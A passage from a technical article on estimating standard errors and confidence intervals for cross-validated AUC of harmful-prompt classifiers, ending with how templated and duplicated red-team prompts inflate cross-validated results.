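- $e_ie_j$ has expected value $c_{\text{diff}}+\mu^2$ for two examples in different folds.

To reproduce the true variance, a formula has to give these products the weights $1/n$, $(q-1)/n$ and $(n-q)/n$. These weights add up to 1, so the result is too large by $\mu^2$, which we can't subtract using only one run. If errors in different folds often coincide, the cause may be a high error rate or a positive covariance, and we can't tell which from the data. The weights in the fold-based formula add up to zero, which removes $\mu^2$ but gives $c_{\text{diff}}$ the wrong weight.

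The theorem leaves room for formulas with a small bias, and for methods that make further fits or further assumptions.

### The spread over repetitions

Dividing the standard deviation of the AUCs from 100 repetitions of K-fold by √100 underestimates the standard error, because the spread of those AUCs reflects only the noise from random splits. The calculation leaves out the sampling variance, which more repetitions do not reduce.

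This example uses the same invented figures as before, a sampling standard deviation of 0.030 and a split-noise standard deviation of 0.012 for one run. If the estimates are normally distributed, the supposed 95% interval performs as follows.

| Repetitions | Spread divided by √R | True standard deviation | How often the "95%" interval contains the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0038 | 0.0302 | 19% |
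| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0300 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0300 | 2% |

More computation makes the confidence interval worse, including when the developer treats the 500 fold results from 100 runs of five-fold cross-validation as independent and divides their standard deviation by √500.

Repetition does make the standard error much steadier if the developer applies the fold-based formula within each run and then averages the 100 variances, without dividing that average by 100. The bias remains. In one of Yousef's simulations, with 60 examples per class and five folds, the standard error from a single run averaged 0.039, with a standard deviation of 0.014 between datasets. Averaging over 1,000 runs cut that standard deviation to 0.004.

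### Smooth and unsmooth estimators

A different approach is to work out how much the AUC would change if each prompt in turn counted slightly more, and to build the standard error from those changes. This approach requires a smooth estimator, one that changes only a little when the weight of one prompt changes a little.

Leave-pair-out is not smooth. Suppose the classifier trained without harmful prompt A and benign prompt B scores them 0.62 and 0.61, so the pair counts as 1. If a slight change in the training data lowers A's score by 0.02, the pair counts as 0. The only value in between is ½, for an exact tie. A single K-fold run has the same problem, because it compares each pair at most once.

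With 1,000 repetitions of paired K-fold, 1,000 classifiers score both A and B. Suppose 630 of them score A higher, so the pair's average is 0.63. Suppose 800 of the classifiers trained on another harmful prompt, C, and that 520 of those scored A higher (65%), as did 110 of the other 200 (55%). If C counts slightly more, training sets that contain C become slightly more likely, and the pair's average rises gradually from 0.63 towards 0.65. Only the weights on the 1,000 results change, so the developer does not have to retrain anything. In leave-pair-out, A and B have only one possible training set, which always has all the weight.

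Yousef's two papers disagree about which estimators are smooth. *A Leisurely Look* describes a single K-fold run as smooth if one averages within folds first, although its abstract names repeated K-fold as the only smooth method of the three it recommends. The later paper, on standard errors, classes every single run as unsmooth and treats repeated K-fold as smooth when one averages each pair over the repetitions first. The later account is preferable because a single run gives each pair at most one result, regardless of the order in which one adds them up. For repeated K-fold, both orders of averaging give the same AUC, so the order matters only when working out how the AUC responds to a change of weight.

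### From small changes of weight to a standard error

The influence function measures how fast an estimate changes as one observation gains weight. Yousef first gives each harmful prompt a weight of $1/n_1$. He then raises prompt C's weight to $(1-\varepsilon)/n_1+\varepsilon$ and lowers every other harmful prompt's weight to $(1-\varepsilon)/n_1$, so the weights still add up to 1. This changes the AUC in two ways.

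First, C's own comparisons get more weight. If C scores higher than 95% of benign prompts and the overall AUC is 0.87, this raises the AUC at a rate of 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08.

Second, training sets that contain C become more likely. With $q_1$ harmful prompts in each fold, the probability of a training set changes at a relative rate of $q_1$ if it contains C and $q_1-n_1$ if it does not. With 40 harmful prompts in five folds, those rates are +8 and −32. For prompts A and B above, the pair's average therefore changes at a rate of

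$$\frac{520\times 8-110\times 32}{1000}=0.64,$$

so raising C's weight by 0.01 moves the average from 0.63 to about 0.636. The mean of these rates over all pairs is $T_C$, the effect of C through training. C's total influence is

$$U_C=\big(\mathrm{AUC}_C-\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}\big)+T_C,$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_C$ is the average result of C's own comparisons. After doing the same for every harmful prompt $i$ and every benign prompt $j$, the developer combines the influences into

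$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}U_i^2+\frac{1}{n_0^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}U_j^2}.$$

If a few prompts have large influences, the AUC would probably have been quite different in a sample without them, so the standard error is large. The two parts of $U_C$ correspond closely to the testing and training effects in O'Connell and Speiser's theory, so in principle the method captures the part of the variance that the fold-based formula misses.

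Yousef derived the formula for Monte Carlo cross-validation and left a closed form for repeated K-fold to later work. With many repetitions, the two methods converge to the same AUC, so the same standard error should work for both. For leave-pair-out, the training part cancels, leaving a simple formula that treats the results as independent.

### How the influence function did in a test

Yousef tested the method on linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, and quadratic discriminant analysis, which allows a curved one. The simulated datasets had 10 to 60 examples per class and two or four normally distributed inputs. Each cross-validation ran 1,000 times, with two, five or ten folds. The table gives the results for the linear classifier with four inputs. Its fold-based column shows the version that averages the variances over the repetitions.

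| Examples per class | Folds | True standard deviation | Influence function, average | Fold-based, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.119 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.087 | 0.077 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
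| 60 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.042 |

The influence function estimate was too low on average in all 30 settings with published results. With five or ten folds, the fold-based estimate was closer to the true value in 19 of 20 settings.

The likely reason is that cross-validation offers too few training sets to average over. With 10 examples per class and five folds, each fold contains two examples of a class, so there are only $\binom{10}{2}=45$ possible training sets per class. Each held-out example has only nine, one for each possible partner in its fold. The bootstrap draws 10 times with replacement, which allows 10 billion sequences of draws, and the method works well there. With 10 examples per class and the quadratic classifier, the bootstrap AUC had a true standard deviation of 0.136. The testing part of the formula alone gave 0.081, and adding the training part raised the estimate to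 0.133. For ten-fold cross-validation on the same problem, the true value was 0.147 and the formula gave 0.102 with or without the training part.

Two folds allow the most training sets, and in all ten two-fold settings the influence function estimate of the standard error was more accurate than the fold-based one. But two-fold classifiers train on only half the data. In the first row of the table, the two-fold AUC averaged 0.68, while classifiers trained on all the examples had a true AUC of 0.74. A more accurate standard error is not much use when the AUC is this biased, so smoothness has yet to produce better intervals in practice.

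Yousef does not explain why the fold-based estimate does so well when its assumptions are false. Part of the reason may be that two errors offset each other. The formula omits the covariance between folds, which makes the estimate too small. But it also includes the noise in each within-fold AUC from comparing only a few pairs, which makes the estimate too large because averaging over many repetitions removes that noise from the final AUC. With O'Connell and Speiser's simulated value of 0.06 for the variance of pair-specific effects and 10 examples per class, this noise would add about 0.0054 to the estimate for ten folds and 0.0006 for two. The true variances in those settings are about 0.022 and 0.016, respectively. This would explain why the estimate is close with ten folds and much too small with two, and it also means that the formula may not work as well for other classifiers.

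### DeLong's formula and the normal limit

The standard formula for the AUC of a fixed classifier on a separate test set is that of DeLong and colleagues (1988). For each harmful example, it takes the share of benign examples that score lower, and for each benign example, the share of harmful examples that score higher, with ties counted as half. If $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ are the sample variances of these two sets of shares, then

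$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{S_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{S_0^2}{n_0}}.$$

The three harmful and four benign prompts in the earlier ROC example had an AUC of 0.79. Their harmful shares are 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and their benign shares are 0.33, 0.83, 1 and 1. The standard error is 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.17, even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. A common remedy is to compute the interval for the log-odds of the AUC and convert it back, which gives 0.28 to 0.97. Neither interval is useful when the filter ranks every pair correctly, because the standard error is then zero.

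LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015) adapted this approach to cross-validation in *Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates*. Their formula treats each fold's classifier as fixed and calculates the variance from the held-out scores, so it needs no further fits. According to O'Connell and Speiser, both formulas estimate the variance from testing effects but omit the variance from training effects. But in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) describe LeDell and colleagues' standard error as consistent, meaning that it approaches the right value as the sample grows. Both descriptions can be correct if the interval is for the average AUC of the K classifiers fitted in that run, since their training data are then fixed. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for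 Test Error* (2020) provides an interval of the same kind for error rates.

An interval for the expected AUC of a classifier trained on $m$ examples has to account for training effects. O'Connell and Speiser prove that with stratified K-fold and a large sample, the cross-validated AUC is approximately normal around that expected AUC. Its variance is the first-order variance from their theory, $(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/n$, where $\sigma_T^2+2\gamma$ comes from the training effects. This holds for any fixed number of folds and repetitions, provided no single example has much effect on the result. If the sample's class balance is random, $\sigma_T^2$ includes its effect on the classifier. The theorem justifies an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors but does not provide the standard error.

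The size of the term that DeLong's formula omits depends on the classifier and the sample size. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulated problem, $\sigma_T^2+2\gamma$ was slightly negative for the AUC, which would make DeLong's standard error about 3% too large. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) describes a case where the omission is harmless. If the model can express the true probability of the positive class, estimating its coefficients has a negligible effect on the distribution of the AUC in large samples. This is because the true probability gives the best possible ranking, and small errors in the coefficients barely change the AUC near its maximum.

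Standard errors are less accurate in small samples. For leave-pair-out, Yousef's influence function formula is the same as DeLong's except that it divides by $n_1$ and $n_0$ instead of $n_1-1$ and $n_0-1$, so the test above also tests DeLong's formula. With 10 examples per class and the quadratic classifier with two inputs, DeLong's standard error would average about 0.107, against a true standard deviation of 0.147. A nominal 95% interval based on that standard error would contain its target roughly 85% of the time. With 60 examples per class and ten folds, the estimated standard error was about 7% too small for the linear classifier and 14% too small for the quadratic one.

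A developer can in principle include the training effects by rerunning the whole procedure on simulated datasets. Cai and colleagues (2025) reweight the examples at random, repeat the cross-validation and separate out the split noise, which takes thousands of fits. O'Connell and Speiser suggest drawing new datasets from an estimated population and applying the original splits to them. How well this works depends on how closely the estimated population resembles the real one, and a close match is hard to get for activations with thousands of dimensions.

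### The Nadeau and Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed a correction for Monte Carlo cross-validation that needs no further fits. Suppose the developer makes $S$ random splits, and that the AUCs from any two splits have correlation $\rho$. If one split's AUC has variance $v$, the average has variance $v[\rho+(1-\rho)/S]$. The sample variance $s^2$ of the $S$ AUCs has expected value $v(1-\rho)$, because it misses whatever the splits have in common. The variance of the average is therefore

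$$s^2\left(\frac1S+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

in expectation. Nadeau and Bengio set $\rho$ equal to the fraction of the data in each test set, so $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the ratio of test examples to training examples.

*Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies* gives the interval for an AUC from 15 random splits with 80% of the data for training, so the ratio of test to training data is 0.25. If the 15 AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the corrected standard error is $0.05\sqrt{1/15+0.25}=0.028$, compared with 0.013 if one treats the splits as independent. The multiplier for the 95% interval is 2.14 (from the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom), so the interval is the average AUC plus or minus 0.060. As the number of splits $S$ grows, $1/S$ shrinks but the 0.25 stays, so this interval does not shrink to zero width, unlike the one based on repetitions.

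The correction's weak point is its assumed correlation. O'Connell and Speiser show that in large samples the correction is exact only if the training effects satisfy a particular equation; otherwise, the standard error can be too large or too small. The correction also assumes that every pair of splits has the same correlation. This is true of independent random splits, but not of the folds in repeated K-fold, where two test folds from the same run never overlap.

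The correction still does well in practice. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a large benchmark study, ranks it among the three best methods, along with nested cross-validation and the conservative-z method. Conservative-z, also from Nadeau and Bengio, repeatedly divides the data in half and compares the results from the two halves. Its average coverage was marginally better than the correction's, but its intervals were somewhat wider and it took more computation. The study recommends 25 splits for the correction on large datasets. It did not test the AUC, but it notes that both of Nadeau and Bengio's methods could in theory apply to it.

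### Nested cross-validation

The strongest evidence on coverage concerns nested cross-validation, which Bates and colleagues developed after finding that the ordinary interval failed badly. Their opening example resembles a probe trained on scarce labels. It has 90 examples and 1,000 inputs, four of them informative, and uses a logistic regression that sets many weights to zero. Intervals meant to have 90% coverage, computed from the variance of the held-out errors divided by $n$, missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

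Nested cross-validation here means a way of measuring the error of a cross-validation estimate, not of choosing a penalty. The developer sets one fold aside and runs cross-validation on the rest, which gives an estimate $\hat A$. A classifier trained on all of the rest has a true performance $A$ and a result $H$ on the fold set aside. Because that fold is new data,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat A-A)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\hat A-H)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(H-A)^2\big].$$

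The left side is the quantity of interest. On the right, the developer can compute $(\hat A-H)^2$ directly from the data and use a standard variance formula to estimate the last term, the ordinary sampling error of a fixed classifier on a test set. The developer averages the difference between these terms over all folds and many random partitions, multiplies by $(K-1)/K$ to adjust for sample size, and takes the square root as the standard error. Bates and colleagues also correct the estimate for the smaller training sets and keep the standard error between the ordinary one and √K times that value. With ten folds and 200 partitions, the procedure as they describe it takes 20,000 fits, although reusing identical training sets would cut this to 11,000.

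According to the benchmark study, nested cross-validation could not handle the AUC, presumably because the original version calculates the last term from the losses of individual examples. Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, show a way around this problem for the concordance index. This index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who has the event sooner. Because it compares pairs, as the AUC does, they replace the usual variance with one designed for the index. DeLong's formula could provide the variance for the AUC.

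The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the true performance in the two papers. The target is 10%.

| Measure and data | Examples | Inputs | Ordinary interval | Nested interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, simulated | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% |
| Error rate, simulated | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% |
| Error rate, simulated | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% |
| Concordance index, simulated | 100 | 10 | 22% | 7% |
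| Concordance index, simulated | 100 | 150 | 36% | 13% |
| Concordance index, gene activity in cancer | 150 | 180 | 21% | 11% |

The nested intervals came much closer to the target in every row. The ordinary intervals did worst when there were more inputs than examples, which is the case for nearly every probe. In the row with 150 inputs, the average standard error rose from 0.027 to 0.063, but this row is the least certain because it comes from only 100 simulated datasets.

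None of the results in the table are for an AUC, but the concordance index is close enough to the AUC that similar failures are likely. A developer who adapts the method should avoid very small folds, because with 40 harmful prompts and ten folds, DeLong's formula would have to estimate the last term from four harmful prompts at a time, compared with eight if there were five folds. Refitting a fine-tuned language model thousands of times takes too much compute, so the Nadeau and Bengio correction with 15 to 25 splits is more realistic for such a model.

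## Which classifier the estimate describes

Cross-validation tests classifiers trained on parts of the data, so its result is better evidence of the AUC a training recipe achieves on average than of whether a particular classifier is better or worse than that average. A developer who trains a probe on 100 prompts and reports a cross-validated AUC of 0.87 usually means that this probe has an AUC of about 0.87, although cross-validation never tested it.

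### Conditional and mean performance

Let $D$ be the labelled dataset and $h_D$ the classifier trained on all of it. Conditional performance is the true AUC of that one classifier,

$$A_D=P\big(h_D(X)>h_D(Z)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(h_D(X)=h_D(Z)\big),$$

where $X$ is a new harmful example, $Z$ is a new benign one and $h_D$ stays fixed. Another team using the same recipe on its own 100 prompts would get a different classifier with a different $A_D$. Mean performance, $\bar A=\mathbb E[A_D]$, is the average over all datasets of that size.

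A training method that is better on average can produce the worse classifier on a particular dataset. Yousef (2019), in *AUC*, compares linear and quadratic discriminant analysis in a simulation with 20 training examples per class and four inputs. The mean true AUC was 0.771 for linear and 0.716 for quadratic. The gap of 0.054 had a standard deviation of 0.034 across training sets, so if it is roughly normal, the quadratic classifier was better on about 6% of training sets.

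### What each method seems designed to estimate

Leave-one-out scores each example with a classifier trained on all the others. If removing one example hardly changes the classifier, this is almost like testing $h_D$, the classifier trained on the full dataset, on $n$ new examples. K-fold works the same way but with somewhat smaller training sets. Yousef therefore says both methods appear to be designed to estimate the conditional performance of $h_D$.

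Repeated K-fold averages each example's result over many training sets. This only partly resembles the average in the definition of $\bar A$, because all those training sets come from the same 100 prompts.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, points out that the expected K-fold estimate of prediction error is the average error of classifiers trained on random samples of the reduced size. The same holds for the AUC when the folds are stratified and one classifier scores both members of each pair, so for all three methods the expected estimate is the mean AUC at a slightly smaller sample size. To be a good guide to $A_D$ in particular, an estimate would also have to be higher on datasets that produce better classifiers.

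### Splitting the error

Yousef's decomposition shows how much this matters. Write $\hat A$ for the estimate. Its error as an estimate of the conditional AUC is

$$\hat A-A_D=(\hat A-\bar A)-(A_D-\bar A).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over datasets gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat A-A_D)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\hat A-\bar A)^2\big]+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_{\hat A}.$$

Here $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of the true AUC between datasets, $\sigma_{\hat A}$ is that of the estimate, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The last term is twice their covariance, because $A_D-\bar A$ averages zero. Yousef divides the equation by $\sigma_A\sigma_{\hat A}$, which puts $\rho$ in a term of its own:

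$$\frac{\mathbb E[(\hat A-A_D)^2]}{\sigma_A\sigma_{\hat A}}=\frac{\mathbb E[(\hat A-\bar A)^2]}{\sigma_A\sigma_{\hat A}}+\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_{\hat A}}-2\rho.$$

The estimate is closer to the conditional AUC than to the mean AUC when $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_A/(2\sigma_{\hat A})$. If the conditional AUC varies much less than the estimate, even a weak correlation exceeds this threshold. The decomposition holds for any estimator, including those that do not use cross-validation.

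### Yousef's simulation

Yousef generated two classes of normally distributed examples in five dimensions, with means close enough for the classes to overlap heavily. He ran 1,000 trials at each of ten training sizes. In each trial, he drew a training set, estimated the AUC from it, and then measured the trained classifier's true AUC on 1,000 further examples per class. The table gives results for four of the training sizes, with errors expressed as root mean squares.

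| n | Mean true AUC | SD of true AUC | SD of estimate | Correlation | Error against conditional AUC | Error against mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6181 | 0.0434 | 0.0947 | 0.255 | 0.0973 | 0.0984 |
| 40 | 0.6571 | 0.0308 | 0.0711 | 0.319 | 0.0753 | 0.0783 |
| 100 | 0.6965 | 0.0158 | 0.0454 | 0.342 | 0.0483 | 0.0507 |
| 200 | 0.7141 | 0.0090 | 0.0298 | 0.229 | 0.0327 | 0.0334 |

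The row for 100 examples agrees with the formula:

$$0.0507^2+0.0158^2-2(0.342)(0.0158)(0.0454)=0.00233=0.0483^2.$$

In all ten rows, the estimate is slightly closer to the conditional AUC than to the mean AUC. One passage in Yousef's paper says that every method estimates mean performance in practice, but these numbers support the abstract, which says that the methods estimate both targets with nearly equal accuracy.

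The estimate gives little information about how an individual classifier's true AUC differs from the mean true AUC, even though it is about equally close to both. At $n=100$, when the estimate is 0.05 above its own average, the best straight-line prediction of the true AUC is only about 0.006 above the mean (the slope is $\rho\sigma_A/\sigma_{\hat A}$, or 0.119). Using that prediction reduces the standard deviation of the uncertainty about the classifier's true AUC by only 6%. The estimate is about equally close to both targets mainly because they are close to each other.

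The paper does not make clear which estimator the table shows. The table's caption refers to two lists of formulas that together cover leave-one-out, K-fold, repeated K-fold, Monte Carlo and the bootstrap, while the caption of a figure based on the same experiment names bootstrap estimators. *AUC* has a table with the same figures, row by row, for a bootstrap estimator that averages over 100 resamples, so that is the estimator shown. The size of the bias is also consistent with a bootstrap estimator. At $n=100$ the estimates average 0.6738, which is between the mean true AUCs for 50 and 66 training examples. A bootstrap resample of 100 contains about 63 different examples, whereas five-fold cross-validation would train on 80 and average about 0.69. The simulation is therefore only indirect evidence about cross-validation.

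*AUC* also includes two bootstrap estimators designed for conditional performance, .632 and .632+, which mix in the AUC on the training data. At $n=100$ their correlations with the true AUC were 0.349 and 0.345, hardly better than 0.342. The training AUC had the highest correlation, 0.360, even though its average of 0.777 was badly inflated.

### Why the correlation is weak

By chance, a dataset's examples may be easy to classify, which raises the estimate, or good to learn from, which raises the classifier's true AUC. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a red team happens to write 40 unusually blatant harmful prompts. A probe easily separates them from the benign ones and gets a high cross-validated AUC, but it has seen few subtle attacks and may do worse than average on new prompts.

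For linear regression by least squares, the two kinds of luck can be completely unrelated. Bates and colleagues prove this under the model

$$y_i=x_i^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i,$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent of the inputs and of each other and are normal with constant variance. The measure of performance is squared error. Their theorem states that, given the inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the model trained on the same data.

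The proof is short:

1. The trained model's true error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients $\hat\theta$.
2. Adding any linear function of the inputs to all the outcomes shifts the fit in every fold by that same function. The held-out errors stay the same, so the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the full fit.
3. In this model, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are independent given the inputs, a standard result of regression theory.

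If a second team had the same inputs but freshly drawn outcomes, its cross-validated error would estimate the error of the first team's model as well as the first team's own cross-validated error does. The theorem covers leave-one-out, K-fold, the bootstrap, Mallows's $C_p$ (a formula that corrects the training error without resampling) and a single split followed by retraining on all the data, all of which depend only on the residuals.

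Write $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ for the true error of the trained model and $\mathrm{Err}_X$ for its average over all outcomes that could have accompanied the same inputs. The independence then gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}-\mathrm{Err}_{XY})^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}-\mathrm{Err}_X)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Err}_{XY}\mid X)\big].$$

Bates and colleagues next assume normally distributed inputs and let the number of inputs grow in proportion to the number of examples, while always staying below it. The last term then shrinks only as $1/n$, as fast as the variance of a typical estimate, while the variance of $\mathrm{Err}_X$ shrinks as $1/n^2$. Cross-validation therefore estimates the mean error better than the trained model's error however large the sample is, and its correlation with the trained model's error tends to zero. In a simulation with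 100 examples and 20 inputs, that correlation was below 1%.

Similar conclusions appeared much earlier. Zhang (1993), in *On the Estimation of Prediction Errors in Linear Regression Models*, judged estimates by their correlation with the conditional error and found that good estimates are generally not possible. Zhang (1995), in *Assessing Prediction Error in Nonparametric Regression*, found the prediction error almost impossible to estimate for methods that do not assume a particular curve. A simulation in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) shows the same pattern for a linear model with 90 examples. Over 1,000 datasets, the true error behaved like its mean plus independent noise.

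### Beyond least squares

A probe is usually a regularised logistic regression, which the theorem does not cover. The large-sample result does not apply to a probe with 4,096 inputs and 100 prompts either, because it needs more examples than inputs. The only evidence for such classifiers comes from simulations. With unpenalised logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation, though larger than for least squares, and the estimate was slightly closer to the mean error than to the trained classifier's error. With ridge regression, the correlation rose with the penalty, to as much as 15%. They suggest that a regularised model overfits less, so the data are more like unseen data when used for testing.

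In Bates and colleagues' experiment with sparse logistic regression on 90 examples and 1,000 inputs, the choice of target hardly affected the coverage of the intervals. The ordinary 90% interval missed the trained classifier's error in 28% of trials and the mean error in 30%. Their nested cross-validation intervals are for the trained classifier's error. They chose that target because they could estimate how far cross-validation estimates typically fall from it, not because cross-validation estimates it better than the mean error.

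O'Connell and Speiser's division of the variance into testing and training effects implies a further limit to the claim, although they do not draw this conclusion. A training effect moves the cross-validated estimate and the deployed classifier's true performance by about the same amount, so it cancels in their difference. If joint effects are small, the estimate has variance $\sigma_V^2/n$ around the deployed classifier's performance and $(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/n$ around the mean. For the Brier score in their simulated problem, the first variance is 45% smaller than the second, so cross-validation is clearly more accurate for the deployed classifier than for the mean. For the AUC, the first is about 5% larger, so cross-validation is again nearly as accurate for one as for the other.

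Least squares has no such advantage when its model is correct. The true error is then lowest at the correct coefficients, so the small shift in the coefficients caused by a single example barely changes it, and nearly all the variation in true error comes from the joint effects of several examples.

### When the two targets coincide

When the number of inputs is fixed and the number of examples grows, classifiers trained on different datasets become almost equally good. For least squares, Bates and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the true error shrinks as $1/n$, while the noise in the cross-validated estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. The correlation still tends to zero, but the difference between the targets becomes too small to matter.

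Yousef's simulation, which keeps the number of inputs fixed at five, shows much the same pattern. As the number of examples rose from 20 to 200, the standard deviation of the true AUC fell by a factor of 4.8, from 0.0434 to 0.0090, while the standard deviation of the estimate fell by a factor of 3.2. The typical distance between the conditional and the mean AUC was 46% of the estimate's standard deviation at 20 examples, 35% at 100 and 30% at 200. The correlation did not rise steadily and was lower at 200 examples than at 20.

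Nachum and colleagues give a stability condition that does not depend on a particular model. Let $L(h)$ be the true error rate of classifier $h$, and let $h_{-k}$ be the classifier trained without fold $k$. Their measure, squared loss stability, is

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(h_{-k})-L(h_D)\right)^2\right].$$

It is small when the classifiers tested in cross-validation are, on average, about as accurate as the deployed one. They may disagree about individual prompts as long as their error rates match. The measure is at most

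$$(\sigma_m+\sigma_n)^2+(\bar L_m-\bar L_n)^2,$$

where $\bar L$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true error rate for training sets of size $m$ (one fold removed) and size $n$. If both standard deviations are small and a fold's worth of extra data makes little difference, the fold classifiers, the deployed classifier and the recipe's average all have nearly the same error rate.

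Leave-one-out can give a badly wrong estimate even when conditional and mean performance are identical, as they are for the majority rule on coin-toss labels.

Fine-tuned filters are the most likely to violate the condition, because two training runs on the same data can produce filters of different quality. The final run has its own random start, whose effect on the deployed filter's AUC is independent of the cross-validated estimate.

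### Testing the filter itself

*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) describes cross-validation as evaluating a "modeling strategy" rather than one fitted model. That is the right target for many decisions, such as when a developer choosing between two layers or two penalties wants the strategy that works better in general. Yousef argues in *AUC* that mean performance is usually the practical target because practitioners retrain as more data arrive. For example, a team might retrain its filter after every red-team campaign.

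To measure how good a particular filter is before releasing it, a team needs test prompts that were not used in training. If the team trains on 80 of 100 prompts, tests on the other 20 and deploys that same filter, the test result is an unbiased estimate of the filter's AUC. Retraining on all 100 prompts usually improves the filter but leaves no unused prompts to test it. Bates and colleagues show that for least squares, if the model is retrained, the single-split estimate is again closer to mean performance across training sets than to the retrained model's own performance.

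The 2025 paper proposes a compromise in which the developer keeps the classifier from one split and its held-out result, then uses repeated cross-validation to refine that result. A statistical model separates variation between classifiers from noise in testing. The refined estimate still describes the classifier the developer keeps, but that classifier was trained on only part of the data.

A fresh test set has to be fairly large to improve on resampling. In Yousef's setting with 100 training examples, 50 new examples of each class would give a standard error of about 0.052 (assuming normally distributed scores), no better than the resampling estimate's error of 0.0483. Reducing the standard error to 0.0158, the standard deviation of the true AUC between training sets, takes about 540 new examples of each class. With 200 training examples the true AUC varies less, so matching its standard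 deviation takes about 1,600 of each class. With a much smaller test set, a developer can detect a badly broken filter but cannot tell whether the filter is better or worse than the recipe's average.

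## Related prompts in red-team data

The results on variance, intervals and targets all assume that the labelled examples are drawn independently from one population. Red-team prompts rarely meet this assumption, because attackers reuse templates that have worked before, reword the same request and write dozens of prompts in their own style. The cross-validated AUC therefore tends to be too high, because the classifier has trained on near-copies of its test prompts. The interval around it also tends to be too narrow, because 20 versions of one prompt carry less information than 20 unrelated prompts.

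### How prompts come to be related

A jailbreak template is a fixed text, such as a role-play scenario, with a slot for the harmful request, and successful templates spread. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark of dated attacks, draws on two collections, JailbreakChat and JailbreakHub. Some JailbreakHub prompts are variants of the 76 in JailbreakChat. *JailbreaksOverTime* counts two prompts as versions of one template if their first 150 characters match.

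Synthetic datasets can be even more repetitive. For *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built 3,433 of 5,441 prompts by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents and inserting a malicious or harmless instruction. In a random split of the training data, 70.1% of the held-out prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

Other prompts share a request. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one released set of attacks repeated the same request and varied mainly in the string of characters appended to it. They built a replacement with 850 different requests, although all of them use the same kind of attack. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) describes a safety dataset whose developers removed prompts that overlapped too much, then generated four paraphrases of each remaining dual-use prompt. Splitting this dataset at random will put paraphrases of the same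 prompt in both the training and test sets.

Prompts written by the same person are also related. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 red-team attacks by 324 workers, which Anthropic released in 2022. About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each. A classifier trained on such data can learn the habits of a few prolific writers.

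Each attack in that dataset is a conversation, usually of one to four turns. If a developer makes an example from each turn and all the text before it, the later examples contain the earlier ones in full. The workers also saw two replies at each turn and chose the more harmful one. For a refusal detector, two replies to the same prompt are related because they share a subject. With ten replies to every prompt, the detector can do well by learning which subjects the model refuses, without learning to recognize a refusal.

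Even widely used lists of harmful requests contain many near-copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of requests in AdvBench, a list of 520. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% were near-identical to another request. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85. Both lists supplied seeds for later datasets, so a developer who combines several datasets may collect the same request more than once.

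### What a random split leaves in the training set

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates, and divides them at random into ten folds of 100. Each test prompt shares its template with 19 others. Each of those is in the training set with probability 900/999, so on average about 17 are. Leave-one-out keeps all 19 in the training set. The table also covers the case where the 1,000 prompts are 500 pairs of paraphrases.

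| Method | Relatives in training, groups of 20 | Chance that a paraphrase is in training, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fold | 9.5 | 50% |
| Five-fold | 15.2 | 80% |
| Ten-fold | 17.1 | 90% |
| Leave-one-out | 19 | 100% |

Leave-pair-out also leaves every relative in training, since it removes just one prompt of each class.

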